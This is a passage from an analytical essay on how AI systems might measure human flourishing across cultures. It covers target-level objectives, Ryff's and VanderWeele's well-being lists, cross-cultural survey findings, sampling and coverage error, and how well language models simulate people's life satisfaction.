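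Gallup began to include questions about harmony in its World Poll in 2020, according to Nilsson and colleagues, and the World Happiness Report (2022) used measures of balance and peace in one chapter. Both too much work and too little upset balance, so an assistant that maximised balance would have to aim for moderate amounts of most other things.

### Aiming at a level

Policymakers have already treated life satisfaction as something to maximise. Krys and colleagues describe how the OECD found that Japanese students were less satisfied than students elsewhere and told the Japanese government to address the problem. The students' average satisfaction was above the midpoint of the scale, and the OECD had not considered that people in Japan may aim for less satisfaction.

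Designers could instead give an AI system a target level of life satisfaction. Suppose a user, Hana, has told her assistant that she would like a life satisfaction of about 7.5. The assistant predicts that a job abroad would bring it to 9.5, staying near her parents to 7.6, and moving to a cheaper town to 5.5. The table shows each plan's score under three objectives, where s is her predicted satisfaction.

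| Objective | Job abroad | Near her parents | Cheaper town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise: s | 9.5 | 7.6 | 5.5 |
| Aim at 7.5: −(s − 7.5)² | −4.00 | −0.01 | −4.00 |
| Count gains up to 7.5: the smaller of s and 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 5.5 |

The maximiser picks the job abroad. The second objective, which penalises the squared distance from the level Hana wants, picks staying near her parents. It also rates the job abroad and the cheaper town equally, since both are 2 points from her target. But few people who would be content with 7.5 would mind getting 9.5 as much as getting 5.5. Worse, if Hana were already at 9, this objective would reward the assistant for making her less satisfied.

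The third objective avoids both problems. It treats 7.5 as enough, so taking the job abroad and staying near her parents rank equally, and the assistant can choose between them on other grounds, such as what the move would mean for her parents. This fits Krys and colleagues' view that happiness is one of several parts of a good life and that people may want different amounts of each.

The target also depends on how the question is worded. With a squared penalty, the assistant favors the job abroad (9.5) over staying near her parents (7.6) only when the target is above 8.55, halfway between them. The average preference in Nilsson and colleagues' study was 8.39 when the question mentioned a ladder and 8.87 when it did not. A developer who used these averages as targets would therefore have the assistant favor the job abroad only if the question left out the ladder.

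### Wanting little because one has little

The more serious danger is that people may lower their ideals to fit their circumstances, forming what philosophers call adaptive preferences. A woman who has been poor and ill for most of her life may say that a life satisfaction score of 5.5 would be plenty, and an assistant that accepts this as its target will stop helping her sooner than it should.

Suppose two users, Rosa and Erik, both have a life satisfaction of 5. Rosa wants 5.5 and Erik wants 9. The assistant has time to help only one of them, and would raise that person's satisfaction by 1 point. Under a squared penalty for missing the wanted level, helping Rosa achieves nothing, because she moves from half a point below her target to half a point above it. Helping Erik reduces his penalty from 16 to 9. If the assistant only counts gains up to the wanted level, Rosa gains 0.5 and Erik gains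 1, so Erik still gets the help. A maximiser would treat them equally, which is a good argument for maximising even if most people do not want a 10.

We can't tell from the data how common Rosa's situation is. Across countries, ideal and actual satisfaction correlate at 0.68 in Diener's dataset and 0.83 in the newer one. This may be because people want roughly what they have, but a culture that prizes happiness or a habit of choosing high numbers could also raise both ratings. The worry is more pressing if the climate explanation is right and people in harsher places idealise happiness less because their societies lacked the means to pursue it. Their modest ideals would then be partly a product of hardship, and an assistant that respected those ideals would help preserve its effects.

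But hardship cannot fully explain low ideals, since Japan is rich and has some of the lowest in the world, and Latin Americans combine high satisfaction with fairly modest ideals. A low ideal is more suspicious when the person also lacks money, health or safety, so an assistant could check whether she has these before accepting her target. Developers could also set a minimum target that applies whatever the user says. With a minimum of 7, helping Rosa would reduce her squared penalty from 4 to 1, which gives the assistant a reason to help her, though a weaker one than it has to help Erik. But the same minimum would apply to someone who is healthy, secure and content with a 6, and the assistant would keep trying to improve a life she does not want to change.

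## What people mean by flourishing in different cultures

An assistant that keeps trying to improve the life of someone who is already content must be relying on some idea of what that life lacks. Eudaimonic measures provide such ideas as lists. *The Joyful Life* cites a count of at least 45 ways researchers have measured eudaimonia. Ryff looked for qualities that psychologists agreed on, and the resulting six dimensions are among the most frequently cited. VanderWeele looked for things that nearly everyone wants, and his domains underlie both the Global Flourishing Study and the Flourishing AI Benchmark.

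### How Ryff made her list

In the 1980s, well-being researchers mostly measured happiness and life satisfaction. Ryff (1989) objected in *Happiness Is Everything, or Is It?* that these measures came from studies with other aims. Norman Bradburn's 1969 work made the balance of pleasant and unpleasant feelings a standard measure, but he had been studying social change and needed an outcome to track. Another popular questionnaire was designed to identify people who were ageing successfully.

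Ryff built her alternative in five steps.

1. She gathered theories of what it is to function well psychologically, such as Abraham Maslow's account of self-actualisation, Carl Rogers's "fully functioning person", Carl Jung's individuation and Marie Jahoda's criteria of mental health.
2. She looked for qualities that several theories had in common, and arrived at six.
3. For each quality, she described a typical high scorer and a typical low scorer.
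4. Three people wrote about 80 statements for each quality, half to fit each description. Ryff discarded the ambiguous and repetitive ones and kept 20 per quality.
5. She gave the resulting scales to 321 adults, along with six older questionnaires.

Values enter mainly in the first three steps. The theorists were all European or American and belonged to overlapping schools of thought, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between a Confucian scholar and a Viennese psychiatrist would be. The descriptions in step 3 determine which answers count as better. The last two steps could detect confusing statements, but not important omissions from the theories. The respondents were also an unusual group, since the young adults were recruited through an educational institution and nearly 60% of the middle-aged had completed four years of college.

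Autonomy, positive relations, purpose and personal growth were only loosely related to the older measures, and Ryff concluded that earlier research had missed key aspects of well-being. Her data show that these four scales measure something other than happiness or satisfaction, but only the theories support the claim that what they measure is part of well-being.

### The charge of individualism

In 1999, the psychologist John Chambers Christopher argued that theories of well-being, including Ryff's, assume a Western, individualist idea of the person. Much in her definitions fits his argument. In *Psychological Well-Being Revisited* (2013), Ryff describes someone high in autonomy as able to resist social pressure and judging herself by her own standards, while a low scorer relies on other people's judgement when making important decisions. Someone high in environmental mastery chooses or creates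 surroundings that suit her needs, and adapting to the surroundings she already has is not part of the definition. A person low in self-acceptance wishes to be different from what she is, so a Japanese respondent who values constant self-improvement could score low.

Marecek and Christopher (2018), in *Is Positive Psychology An Indigenous Psychology?*, describe a different, "sociocentric" view of the self that is common across South and Southeast Asia. People with this view understand themselves first through their relationships and roles. Suppose Priya, a user in Chennai, has a brother who wants to borrow her savings to open a shop. She asks her parents what to do and follows their advice to lend him the money. This is low autonomy by Ryff's definition, but someone with a sociocentric view may see consulting her parents as simply what a sensible adult does.

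Other critics have extended the charge to positive psychology as a whole. *Dreaming The American Dream* (2008) accuses the field of treating self-fulfilment as the ultimate goal in life and of having a narrow sense of the social. Cabanas (2018) connects the field's individualism with neoliberal ideology and asks whether the field helps create the dissatisfaction it promises to cure. Lomas, in *Positive cross-cultural psychology*, partly agrees. He writes that psychologists identified many concepts by testing affluent American students and then presented these concepts as universal, though he thinks most of mainstream psychology does the same.

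The charge fits some of Ryff's dimensions better than others. Under her definition of positive relations, people who won't compromise to keep important ties score low, so Priya could gain on that scale for the same decision that lowers her score on another. Ryff anticipated the criticism in 1989, when she conceded that theories like those she drew on are "essentially manifestations of middle-class values", and that her criteria might be unattainable or unattractive for people elsewhere in society. She wanted researchers to study how well such measures fit the ideals of the people they are applied to. A comparison in her later review suggests this is worth doing. In the United States, a sense of personal control predicted higher well-being, while in Japan the better predictor was a lack of strain in relationships.

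Still, showing where an idea came from does not refute it. Autonomy, for example, could be a Western preoccupation and also be good for everyone.

### Autonomy as endorsing what one does

The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan defend a version of this claim in their self-determination theory. They treat autonomy as a psychological need that all people have, but define it as endorsing one's own actions. Its opposite is acting under pressure, and people can depend heavily on others without being pressured by them. Priya acts autonomously if she follows her parents' advice because she believes that a family's money should help the whole family, but not if she gives in because she dreads an argument.

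In a 2003 study, Valery Chirkov, Ryan and colleagues described individualist and collectivist practices to 559 people in South Korea, Russia, Turkey and the United States and asked why they would follow them. The possible reasons ranged from outside pressure to full personal agreement. In all four countries, people whose reasons were closer to full personal agreement reported higher well-being, although which practices people had made their own differed between countries.

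This result is good evidence against the idea that autonomy matters only to individualists. It gives less support to Ryff's scale, because her definition of autonomy combines self-determination with independence, and self-determination theorists defend only the first. The result also shows only that autonomy goes along with well-being, so autonomy, like sleep, could produce well-being everywhere without being one of its components.

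The two definitions lead a developer to build different assistants. An assistant graded on Ryff's scale would have a reason to encourage Priya to make up her own mind. One graded on the self-determination version would do better to find out whether she feels pressured and, if she doesn't, help her write a clear loan agreement.

### VanderWeele's two tests

VanderWeele's list has a simpler justification. He includes a domain only if nearly everyone desires it and people value it for its own sake, as Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues (2025) explain in *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing*. He thinks happiness, health, meaning, character and close relationships meet both criteria. Financial stability does not meet the second, because people want money mostly as a means to other things, so only the longer version of his index includes it. He treats belonging to a religious community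 as a pathway to flourishing, like work or education, but Hilliard and colleagues add faith as a separate domain.

The tests seem reasonable and exclude a lot, but whether a domain passes depends on how broadly one describes it. Nearly everyone wants to be a good person, but far fewer want to be the kind who lends her savings to her brother, or the kind who treats relatives and strangers alike. More people will agree with a broader description, but it gives an assistant less guidance on what to do.

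The questions in the index show the same trade-off. One of the two on character asks whether respondents always act "to promote good in all circumstances", without defining good. Priya can answer 10 because she helped her brother, and so can a judge who would never favour his. Both questions on relationships ask how content respondents are with them, so a hermit with one distant friend can score as high as a woman who eats with twelve relatives every night. The respondents in each pair mostly share a word and mean different things by it.

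The second character question, on giving up some happiness now for greater happiness later, is much more substantive than the first. It is also less obviously about something everyone wants for its own sake, since this kind of patience, like money, may be valued only because it is useful. VanderWeele and colleagues report that older people in most of the Global Flourishing Study's countries are more likely to say they promote good, while willingness to delay happiness tends to fall with age. This is another reason to doubt that the two questions measure one thing. If an assistant raised one answer and lowered the other by the same amount, the character score would not change.

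Requiring near-universal agreement also affects what a measure leaves out. VanderWeele and colleagues include the community a person lives in in their definition of flourishing, and they write that its well-being is part of one's own. But their index covers only individual aspects of flourishing, on the grounds that cultures may agree more about what is good for an individual than about what makes a good community or government. They may well be right, but a rule meant to be neutral between cultures then favours the individual side of life, much as Ryff's critics say her list does.

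Agreement on a word is useful even when people mean different things by it. Whatever else someone means by good relationships, she does not want to be friendless and miserable about it. Researchers can leave the details to survey respondents, who know what they mean, but an assistant that is supposed to improve someone's character or relationships needs those details.

### What the Global Flourishing Study found

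In *Human Flourishing in Cross Cultural Settings*, Wȩziak-Białowolska, McNeely and VanderWeele (2019) tested the domains with 8,873 people in the United States, China, Sri Lanka, Cambodia and Mexico. For the first wave of the Global Flourishing Study, mostly in 2023, Gallup surveyed 202,898 adults in 22 countries, from 1,473 in Türkiye to 38,312 in the United States, and weighted the answers to represent each country's adults. The researchers plan to survey the same people every year until 2027. They chose countries partly for convenience and partly to cover much of the world's population and a range of cultures and religions, but included no low-income country. Mainland China joined in 2024.

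The questionnaire began with a core set of questions on well-being and religion. Experts around the world then suggested additions, more than 150 scholars commented on drafts, and interviewers tested the translated questions in every country. The finished survey covers much more than VanderWeele's domains, including forgiveness, hope, inner peace and balance in life, but the flourishing index still consists of his twelve questions.

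Some results hold almost everywhere. People who attend religious services more than once a week average 7.67 on the index, and those who never attend average 6.86. The first group scores higher in every country, though the gap ranges from 2.33 points in Hong Kong to 0.15 in India, where it could be due to chance. Adults who were abused as children score lower in every country where people were asked about it, by about a third of a point on average after accounting for other childhood circumstances. People with jobs score higher than the unemployed, although the gap is 1.5 points in the United States and close to zero in Kenya.

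Other patterns reverse in some countries. Married people usually score higher than single people, but in India and Tanzania they score lower, by 0.39 and 0.35. More education goes with higher scores in most countries but lower ones in Hong Kong and Australia. Flourishing rises with age in countries including Sweden, Brazil and the United States, but mostly falls in Poland and Tanzania.

Countries can also reach nearly the same score in different ways. Without the questions on money, Hong Kong averages 7.17 and the United States 7.18. VanderWeele and colleagues compared each country's position on 47 separate indicators to find its relative strengths and weaknesses. Trust is among Hong Kong's strengths and the clearest weakness of the United States.

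The survey asked people to rate their lives on qualities the researchers had chosen, so its results don't directly show what those people mean by flourishing. Answers to the index's questions tend to go together. *Coordinated outcome-wide analytic methodology*, which sets out the methods for the study's second wave, reports reliability coefficients from 0.75 in Nigeria to 0.94 in Japan, where 1 would mean perfectly consistent answers. But consistent answers can also come from a cheerful temperament or a habit of choosing high numbers. *The psychometric network of individual flourishing across nationally representative samples* describes an earlier study of over 7,000 young adults in ten countries, in which the links between domains were broadly similar but formed a somewhat different pattern in each country.

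VanderWeele and colleagues analysed each country separately before pooling the results, so they would not have to assume that the questions mean the same thing everywhere. They also ask readers not to treat the ordered country averages as rankings. They claim that there is enough common ground to start measuring, which is weaker than claiming that everyone means the same thing by a good life.

### Asking people to define happiness

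A more direct approach is to let people describe well-being in their own words. Thin (2018), in *Qualitative Approaches to Culture and Well-Being*, says that qualitative research treats well-being as a varied and changing set of feelings and evaluations, not as a quantity. That makes qualitative results harder to compare, so some researchers collect free answers and count what people mention.

Delle Fave, Brdar and colleagues (2016), in *Lay Definitions of Happiness across Nations*, asked 2,799 adults in 12 countries one open question, "What is happiness for you?" Respondents were aged 30 to 60 and lived in cities. Each national sample had equal numbers of men and women, and half of each had been to college. Two samples came from India, one from around Delhi and one from Tamil Nadu in the south. Two trained raters in each country split the answers into separate ideas and sorted them into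 categories, keeping up to six ideas per person. Only 48 people answered that happiness does not exist.

The table shows how many people in six of the samples mentioned each category at least once. The last column covers only people who described happiness as a state of mind.

| Sample | Family | Other relationships | Community or society | A state of mind | Inner harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
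| Norway | 61% | 54% | 6% | 58% | 32% |
| United States | 49% | 28% | 8% | 54% | 42% |
| South India | 38% | 23% | 22% | 62% | 56% |
| North India | 29% | 10% | 12% | 49% | 37% |
| Italy | 20% | 30% | 6% | 87% | 56% |
| Argentina | 10% | 6% | 1% | 77% | 42% |

Two ideas recur nearly everywhere. When people described circumstances, they most often named family and other relationships. When they described a state of mind, they most often named what Delle Fave and colleagues call inner harmony, which includes inner peace, balance and contentment. Inner harmony made up almost 30% of the psychological answers and came first in every country except Croatia, where satisfaction did. The study included no East Asian country, so this result is surprising if one thinks of harmony as an East Asian ideal.

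The differences do not follow the usual division between individualist and collectivist cultures. Delle Fave and colleagues had expected people in collectivist countries to emphasize relationships more, but a country's individualism score did not predict how often its people mentioned them. Norwegians, for example, mentioned family six times as often as Argentinians did. Together, the four cultural dimensions they tested explained less than 6% of the variation in any category. Answers also differed within India, where 16% of the southern sample mentioned religion or spirituality, compared with about 1% of the northern sample.

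Norwegians mentioned family more often than Argentinians partly because they wrote more. The published percentages add up to an average of three categories per person in Norway and 1.2 in Argentina. Family makes up 20% of all category mentions in Norway and 9% in Argentina, so measured this way the gap shrinks from a factor of six to a little over two.

Inner harmony was probably also prominent partly because of who was sampled. People with a college education had more than twice the odds of defining happiness as a state of mind, and half of each sample had a college education. Indian villagers might mention health and family more and inner peace less. Participants were also answering a question about happiness, not flourishing, and the meaning of that word varies between languages. Dictionaries in most of these countries still connect happiness with luck.

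Even answers grouped under inner harmony differed in content. Among people who gave such answers, 70% of Norwegians meant balance, 60% of Italians meant inner peace, and 59% of South Indians and 55% of Americans meant contentment. These groups are small, with only 40 people in Norway's, but an assistant that helped a Norwegian cut down on overtime might be offering something quite different from what a South Indian means by harmony. *Psychometric properties of the Harmony in Life Scale*, a study of South African and Ghanaian samples, also warns that harmony may have different nuances in different cultural groups.

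The answers also bear on the dispute about Ryff. Autonomy, mastery, purpose and personal growth each accounted for less than 4% of the psychological answers. Three of the 116 Americans who described a state of mind mentioned autonomy, compared with about 13% in both Norway and South Africa. We would expect the opposite pattern if autonomy were simply what Americans mean by a happy life. Perhaps Americans take their autonomy for granted, or think it important for reasons other than happiness. But the result suggests Ryff's list reflects the ideals of a particular group of psychologists more than those of the American public.

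### Choosing between kinds of life

Open questions show what comes to people's minds, but not what they would give up for it. In 2020, Shigehiro Oishi and colleagues asked people in nine countries to choose between a happy life, a meaningful life and a psychologically rich life, one full of varied and interesting experiences that change how a person sees things. The happy life was the most popular choice in every country, but between 7% and 17% chose the psychologically rich life, even though choosing it meant giving up the other two.

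In a second study, Oishi and colleagues asked 1,611 Americans and 680 South Koreans what they most regretted, and how their lives would have differed if they could undo it. About 28% of the Americans and 35% of the Koreans said their lives would have been psychologically richer. Someone who regrets not having studied abroad, for instance, may not think that doing so would have made her happier.

VanderWeele's index has no question about a psychologically rich life, and the closest item in Ryff's list is openness to new experiences, which she includes under personal growth. Such a life may not pass VanderWeele's first test if most people can do without it. Yet it is the most important of the three for roughly one person in ten, so a list of things that nearly everyone wants can leave out what some people want most.

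### Shared ingredients and different emphasis

*Relational Well‐Being in Non‐WEIRD Societies* (2026), written from a Chinese perspective, concludes that cultures differ mainly in how much they emphasize the individual and relational parts of a good life. It cites research in which Japanese participants associated happiness with harmonious relationships and Americans associated it with self-esteem and personal achievement, but it stresses that both parts matter in both countries. The other evidence is mostly consistent with this. Close relationships appear in Ryff's list, in VanderWeele's and in ordinary people's definitions, and they seem to matter in every country in both large studies.

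This is encouraging for anyone who wants a single list for an AI system used worldwide. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), a team that includes researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, describe flourishing using VanderWeele's five domains. They also accept that the ingredients of a good life may vary with culture, and they want to let users and communities decide what a system should pursue.

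Even some of the shared ingredients are missing from the lists. Inner harmony is the most common psychological definition of happiness in Delle Fave and colleagues' data, but neither Ryff nor VanderWeele lists it separately. The Global Flourishing Study measures inner peace and balance but excludes both from the index. The index also omits Hong Kong's greatest relative strengths in that study, peace and employment, while including two of its four greatest weaknesses, contentment with relationships and promoting good. An assistant trained to raise the index there would work on those two weaknesses, and it would not be penalized for disturbing people's peace unless their scores on the index's twelve questions also fell.

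## Who is asked: Western samples, online respondents and language models as stand-ins

The flourishing index leaves out inner peace because of how its designers chose the questions, but a measure also depends on the people who answer it. F, the quantity the AI system tries to increase, averages the scores of those who take the final survey and leaves out everyone else. An earlier group of respondents affects which questions the survey includes, because researchers try out questions on them and keep the ones that seem to work.

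Suppose psychologists test ten statements about well-being on students in Ohio. They drop "There is peace in my family" because the students' answers to it correlate only weakly with their answers to the other nine. In a village in Kerala, the same statement might have been the most informative of the ten. Even if a later survey includes the villagers and gives their answers equal weight, it will not include the dropped statement.

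### Where research participants come from

Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan, who introduced the label WEIRD, relied on a count of samples in six leading psychology journals between 2003 and 2007. Western industrialised countries, with 12% of the world's population, supplied 96% of the samples, and the United States alone supplied 68%. In one of the journals, two thirds of the American samples consisted entirely of psychology undergraduates.

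A narrow sample does no harm if people everywhere are alike in the relevant respect. Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan therefore compared findings across societies and found that WEIRD participants were often unusual. One example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. American students saw the lines as equal only when one was about a fifth longer than the other, while the illusion barely affected San foragers in the Kalahari. Some findings may still hold everywhere, but researchers can't tell which ones until they test other populations.

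Samples have become only slightly broader since then. Thalmayer, Toscanelli and Arnett (2021), in *The Neglected 95% Revisited*, repeated the count for 2014 to 2018 and found that a little over 60% of samples were still American. Most of the decline in the American share was offset by samples from other English-speaking countries and Western Europe. They estimated that the journals' samples still left out 89% of the world's population. Well-being research is skewed in the same way, and about half of the pooled data on ideal affect came from the United States. The Global Flourishing Study covers much more of the world, but VanderWeele had chosen the questions in its index before the study began.

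### Who is offline

An AI company will usually survey people online, because that is where its users are. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, estimates that about 6.3 billion people, or 76% of the world's population, use the internet in 2026 and about 2 billion do not (reported in IT-Online's *Despite 6,3bn people online, digital divides persist*, 2026). The share of people online is 93% in high-income countries and 32% in low-income ones, 82% in urban areas and 63% in rural ones, and 79% among men and 74% among women. It is 86% among people aged 15 to 24 and 74% among everyone else. In the previous edition of the ITU's estimates, 96% of offline people lived in low- and middle-income countries (reported in TV Technology's *ITU*, 2025).

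Leaving these people out causes coverage error, the error that arises when some of the population could never have been sampled. Its size follows from the definition of an average. If p is the share of people who are offline, then

true mean = (1 − p) × online mean + p × offline mean

Subtracting this from the online mean gives

coverage error = p × (online mean − offline mean)

If 40% of a country's people are offline, and average life satisfaction is 6.5 among people online and 5.0 among people offline, the true mean is 0.6 × 6.5 + 0.4 × 5.0 = 5.9. An online survey will give about 6.5, which is 0.6 too high. This error equals the offline share multiplied by the gap between the two groups, 0.4 × 1.5.

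The number of respondents does not appear in the formula, so a bigger survey doesn't shrink the gap between the online mean and the true mean. With a typical spread of answers, the mean of a random sample of 1,000 online people will usually be within about 0.15 of the online mean, and the mean of a sample of a million within about 0.005. Both will be about 0.6 away from the true mean, but the larger sample will look far more trustworthy.

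Coverage error can also distort comparisons between countries. Suppose people who are online are 1.5 points more satisfied than people who are offline in every country. By the ITU's figures, 7% of people are offline in a typical high-income country and 68% in a typical low-income one, so an online survey would overestimate average satisfaction by about 0.1 points in the first and 1.0 in the second. If people in the poorer country were really 1 point less satisfied, they would appear almost as satisfied as people in the richer one.

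Online surveys could also slightly understate how well people are doing in some countries. Older people are less often online, and in Sweden and the United States, for example, they tend to score higher on flourishing.

### Who joins a paid panel

Most online research includes only people who have signed up to a site that pays them to answer surveys, have time for the work and find the pay worthwhile. Researchers then often select the more experienced among them. For *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) recruited Americans through the website Prolific, which Nilsson and colleagues also used for their ladder experiment, and accepted only people who had completed at least 100 surveys and had an approval rating of 95% or more.

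In their first round, 3,746 people finished the survey, and the researchers excluded 696 of them. Most of those excluded had spent less than 30 seconds choosing between two life stories, each several paragraphs long. The others, about 15%, had failed checks for AI use. However, Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, cites evidence that AI agents can now pass as human respondents and get through standard quality checks, so a developer who pays for human answers may still be getting some from a language model.

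All these rules are sensible guards against careless or automated answers, but they leave a sample of people who are patient, used to questionnaires and willing to work for small payments. Those traits could easily be related to how satisfied people are, or to what they want from an assistant.

### Phone, face-to-face and web answers

The same person may also answer a question differently on the phone than on the web. The Pew Research Center (2015), in *From Telephone to the Web*, randomly assigned about 3,000 members of its American panel to answer the same 60 questions on the phone or on the web. On the phone, 62% said they were very satisfied with their family life, compared with 44% on the web. For social life, the figures were 43% and 29%.

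Because Pew assigned people at random, differences between the two groups cannot explain gaps this large. The likely reason is that people prefer not to tell a stranger that their family life is disappointing. If so, the web answers are probably more candid.

Face-to-face interviews also involve a stranger, but Dolan and Kavetsos (2016), in *Happy Talk*, found that people in a large UK survey reported higher well-being on the phone than in person. The survey did not assign people to the two methods at random, so part of this difference may come from who was phoned. If talking to an interviewer raises scores, face-to-face surveys should also produce higher scores than web surveys, but neither study compared those two directly.

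A developer might compare users' answers in an app with a national average from a phone survey. The users would seem less satisfied than the rest of the country even if they were not, and the developer could wrongly conclude that the app was harming them. The developer can avoid this by comparing users with each other, or with their own earlier answers in the same app.

### What reweighting can repair

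Researchers usually reweight an unbalanced sample, counting some respondents more than others so that it matches the population on characteristics that official statistics record. Abdel Haq and colleagues weighted their sample to match a US government survey in age, gender, race, education and income.

The invented country above shows how far this can go. Suppose its population consists of four groups:

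| Group | Share of population | Average life satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Urban, online | 40% | 6.8 |
| Urban, offline | 10% | 5.6 |
| Rural, online | 20% | 5.9 |
| Rural, offline | 30% | 4.8 |

Half the population is rural, but only a third of the online respondents are. An analyst therefore counts each rural respondent 1.5 times and each urban respondent 0.75 times. The estimate falls from 6.5 to 6.35, which removes a quarter of the error. This corrects the balance between town and country, but it still uses online villagers, who average 5.9, to represent offline villagers, who average 4.8.

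If offline people were as satisfied as online people in the same kind of place, the true mean would have been 6.35 and reweighting would have worked perfectly. Matching on income and age as well might bring the estimate closer to 5.9, because poverty may partly explain why offline people are less satisfied. But the analyst can't learn from online answers how much of the gap remains. And if nobody in a region is online, the survey has no respondents there to weight more heavily.

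The same limit applies to paid panels. Abdel Haq and colleagues' weights give poorer and less educated Americans their proper share of the sample, but weighting cannot show whether people who have completed 100 paid surveys want the same things from life as people who would never take one.

The reliable remedy is to interview some of the missing people. Interviewing 200 randomly chosen offline people in person would improve the estimate more than adding a million online respondents. Combined with a large online survey, their answers would usually put the estimate within about 0.13 of the true mean. Even if the interviewers' presence raised the offline scores by 0.3, the estimate would rise by only 0.12.

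### Whose preferences train AI models

Developers already train language models on the judgements of particular groups of people, though mostly without asking about well-being. People choose the better of two responses to the same request, and the developers train the model to produce more responses like the chosen ones. These groups can be very small. OpenAI used about 40 contractors to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*).

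Researchers have since tried to ask more people. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated the responses. The participants also described their backgrounds and values, so other researchers can check whose preferences a model trained on the data would follow. The dataset includes samples designed to mirror the populations of the UK and the United States. But the participants came from the online platform Prolific and nearly all the conversations were in English, so someone who speaks only Bengali could hardly take part, and reweighting the data later would not add their views.

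In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, Brazil, France, Italy and India, and released a dataset of nearly 200,000 comparisons in several languages. They found that people's preferences varied much more than the responses of 21 leading models. As with the dropped statement, the options limit what respondents can express. If both responses encourage a user to follow her own dreams, an annotator who would rather she consulted her family cannot say so, and recruiting more people like him would not help. The researchers therefore deliberately generated responses that differed from one another.

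Wider samples are an improvement, but of the five countries Zhang and colleagues sampled, only one is in Asia and none is in Africa. Participants in both datasets said which response they preferred but did not say whether it had made their lives better.

Preference training also does not seem to teach models much about people in different countries. Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, trained five models on preferences labelled either by people or by a GPT model. They tested how well each model reproduced survey answers from people in 59 countries. In most cases, the training did not improve the models' overall accuracy or make their accuracy more even across countries.

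### Asking a language model instead

A developer who cannot reach some people might ask a language model to answer for them, a practice known as silicon sampling. Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating human well-being with large language models*, tested how well this works for life satisfaction. They took 1,000 people from each of 64 countries in the World Values Survey and turned each person's answers to other questions into a short profile, which included their country, age, income, health, religion and trust in the police. Four models then predicted how satisfied each person was with life.

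For comparison, the researchers fitted ordinary regressions to 80% of the respondents and tested all the methods on the remaining 20%. The table gives the average distance between predicted and actual scores. The other two columns come from the study's preprint, *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025).

| | Average error | Mean score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's own answers | | 7.0 | 2.3 |
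| Regression | 1.37 | | |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.57 | 6.9 | 1.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.57 | 7.0 | 1.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 1.57–1.80 | 7.3 | 1.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.80 | 6.0 | 1.2 |

These errors are large. If people's answers followed a bell curve, guessing 7 for everybody would be wrong by about 1.8 points on average, so the worst model did roughly as well as a guess that ignored the profiles. But Gemma's guesses were also one point too low on average, which a developer could correct after seeing some real answers.

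The comparison somewhat favors the regressions, which were fitted to tens of thousands of real answers to the same question, while the models were given none. The models also used a scale starting at 0, although the survey's scale starts at 1. The result is still useful to a developer who has survey data, because a regression is cheaper and more accurate. A developer with no survey data would have to rely on a model without knowing how wrong it was.

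The models' predictions also varied much less than people's real answers. Some narrowing is normal because the profiles leave out private events, such as a recent divorce or a quarrel with a neighbour. But these events mostly cancel out in an average over 1,000 people, so leaving them out should have little effect on country averages, and the models understated the differences between countries too. After adjustment for people's circumstances, countries' actual life satisfaction ranged from 2.1 points below the US level to 1.0 above it. The models' predictions mostly stayed within half a point of the US level, and Llama's within 0.2. Mexicans, Colombians and Peruvians were more satisfied than Americans in similar circumstances, but the models predicted that they would be equally satisfied or less so.

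Every method made its largest errors for people who rated their satisfaction at 4 or below, and the language models were especially inaccurate for this group. A developer who used these predictions to give extra weight to the worst off would often fail to identify them.

In predicting life satisfaction, the models also gave too little weight to income and to how much freedom people felt they had, and too much to education, unemployment and poor health. An assistant rewarded for raising these predicted scores would get too much reward for recommending another degree and too little for helping people gain more say over their own lives.

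### Why the errors are larger in some countries

Prediction errors were smaller in countries with higher incomes, more internet use and higher scores on the UN's Human Development Index, and larger in more unequal countries. Pataranutaporn and colleagues think this is because the models were trained mostly on text from rich, well-connected countries. That is plausible, but internet use, income and development tend to rise together, so the pattern cannot show which of them matters. Poorer countries may also have more people with low life satisfaction, whose scores even the regressions predicted badly.

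The relationship between income and satisfaction is better evidence. Satisfaction rises more steeply with income in less developed countries than in more developed ones. All four language models predicted almost the same slope for both groups, which was too shallow for the less developed countries and too steep for the more developed ones.

Jian and colleagues also found that the nine open models they tested, mostly from 2023 and 2024, were generally more accurate on 160 questions about values for richer countries and those with more internet use. When the most accurate model simulated Iraqis, its answers were closer to those of real Americans than to those of real Iraqis on more than half the questions. For example, over 95% of Iraqis say they trust their family completely, compared with about 60% of Americans, but the model predicted around 40% for both.

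According to *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026), models that answer as a "typical person", with no country named, give answers close to those of people in Catholic Europe. Naming another country moves the answers only part of the way towards those of people in that country.

### Unicorn voices and dinosaur companions

Pataranutaporn and colleagues suspected that the models also rely too much on how similar things sound, and tested this with variables that nobody could have written about before.

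1. They invented pairs of habits, such as listening to unicorn voices and having a dinosaur companion.
2. They gave the models fabricated research papers in which one habit in each pair was linked to higher life satisfaction and the other to lower.
3. They wrote five more habits that lay between the two in meaning, such as hearing messages from mythical beings and befriending creatures that speak riddles. The papers did not mention these.
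4. They added one habit at a time to a person's profile and recorded the model's prediction.

Predictions from GPT-4o mini and Gemma changed smoothly from one end of the series to the other. If the models had learned only what the papers reported, their predictions should not have differed across the five habits in between. Llama's predictions changed less consistently, and Claude's hardly changed. The pattern reversed when the researchers swapped the two findings, and papers on unrelated invented topics did not produce it.

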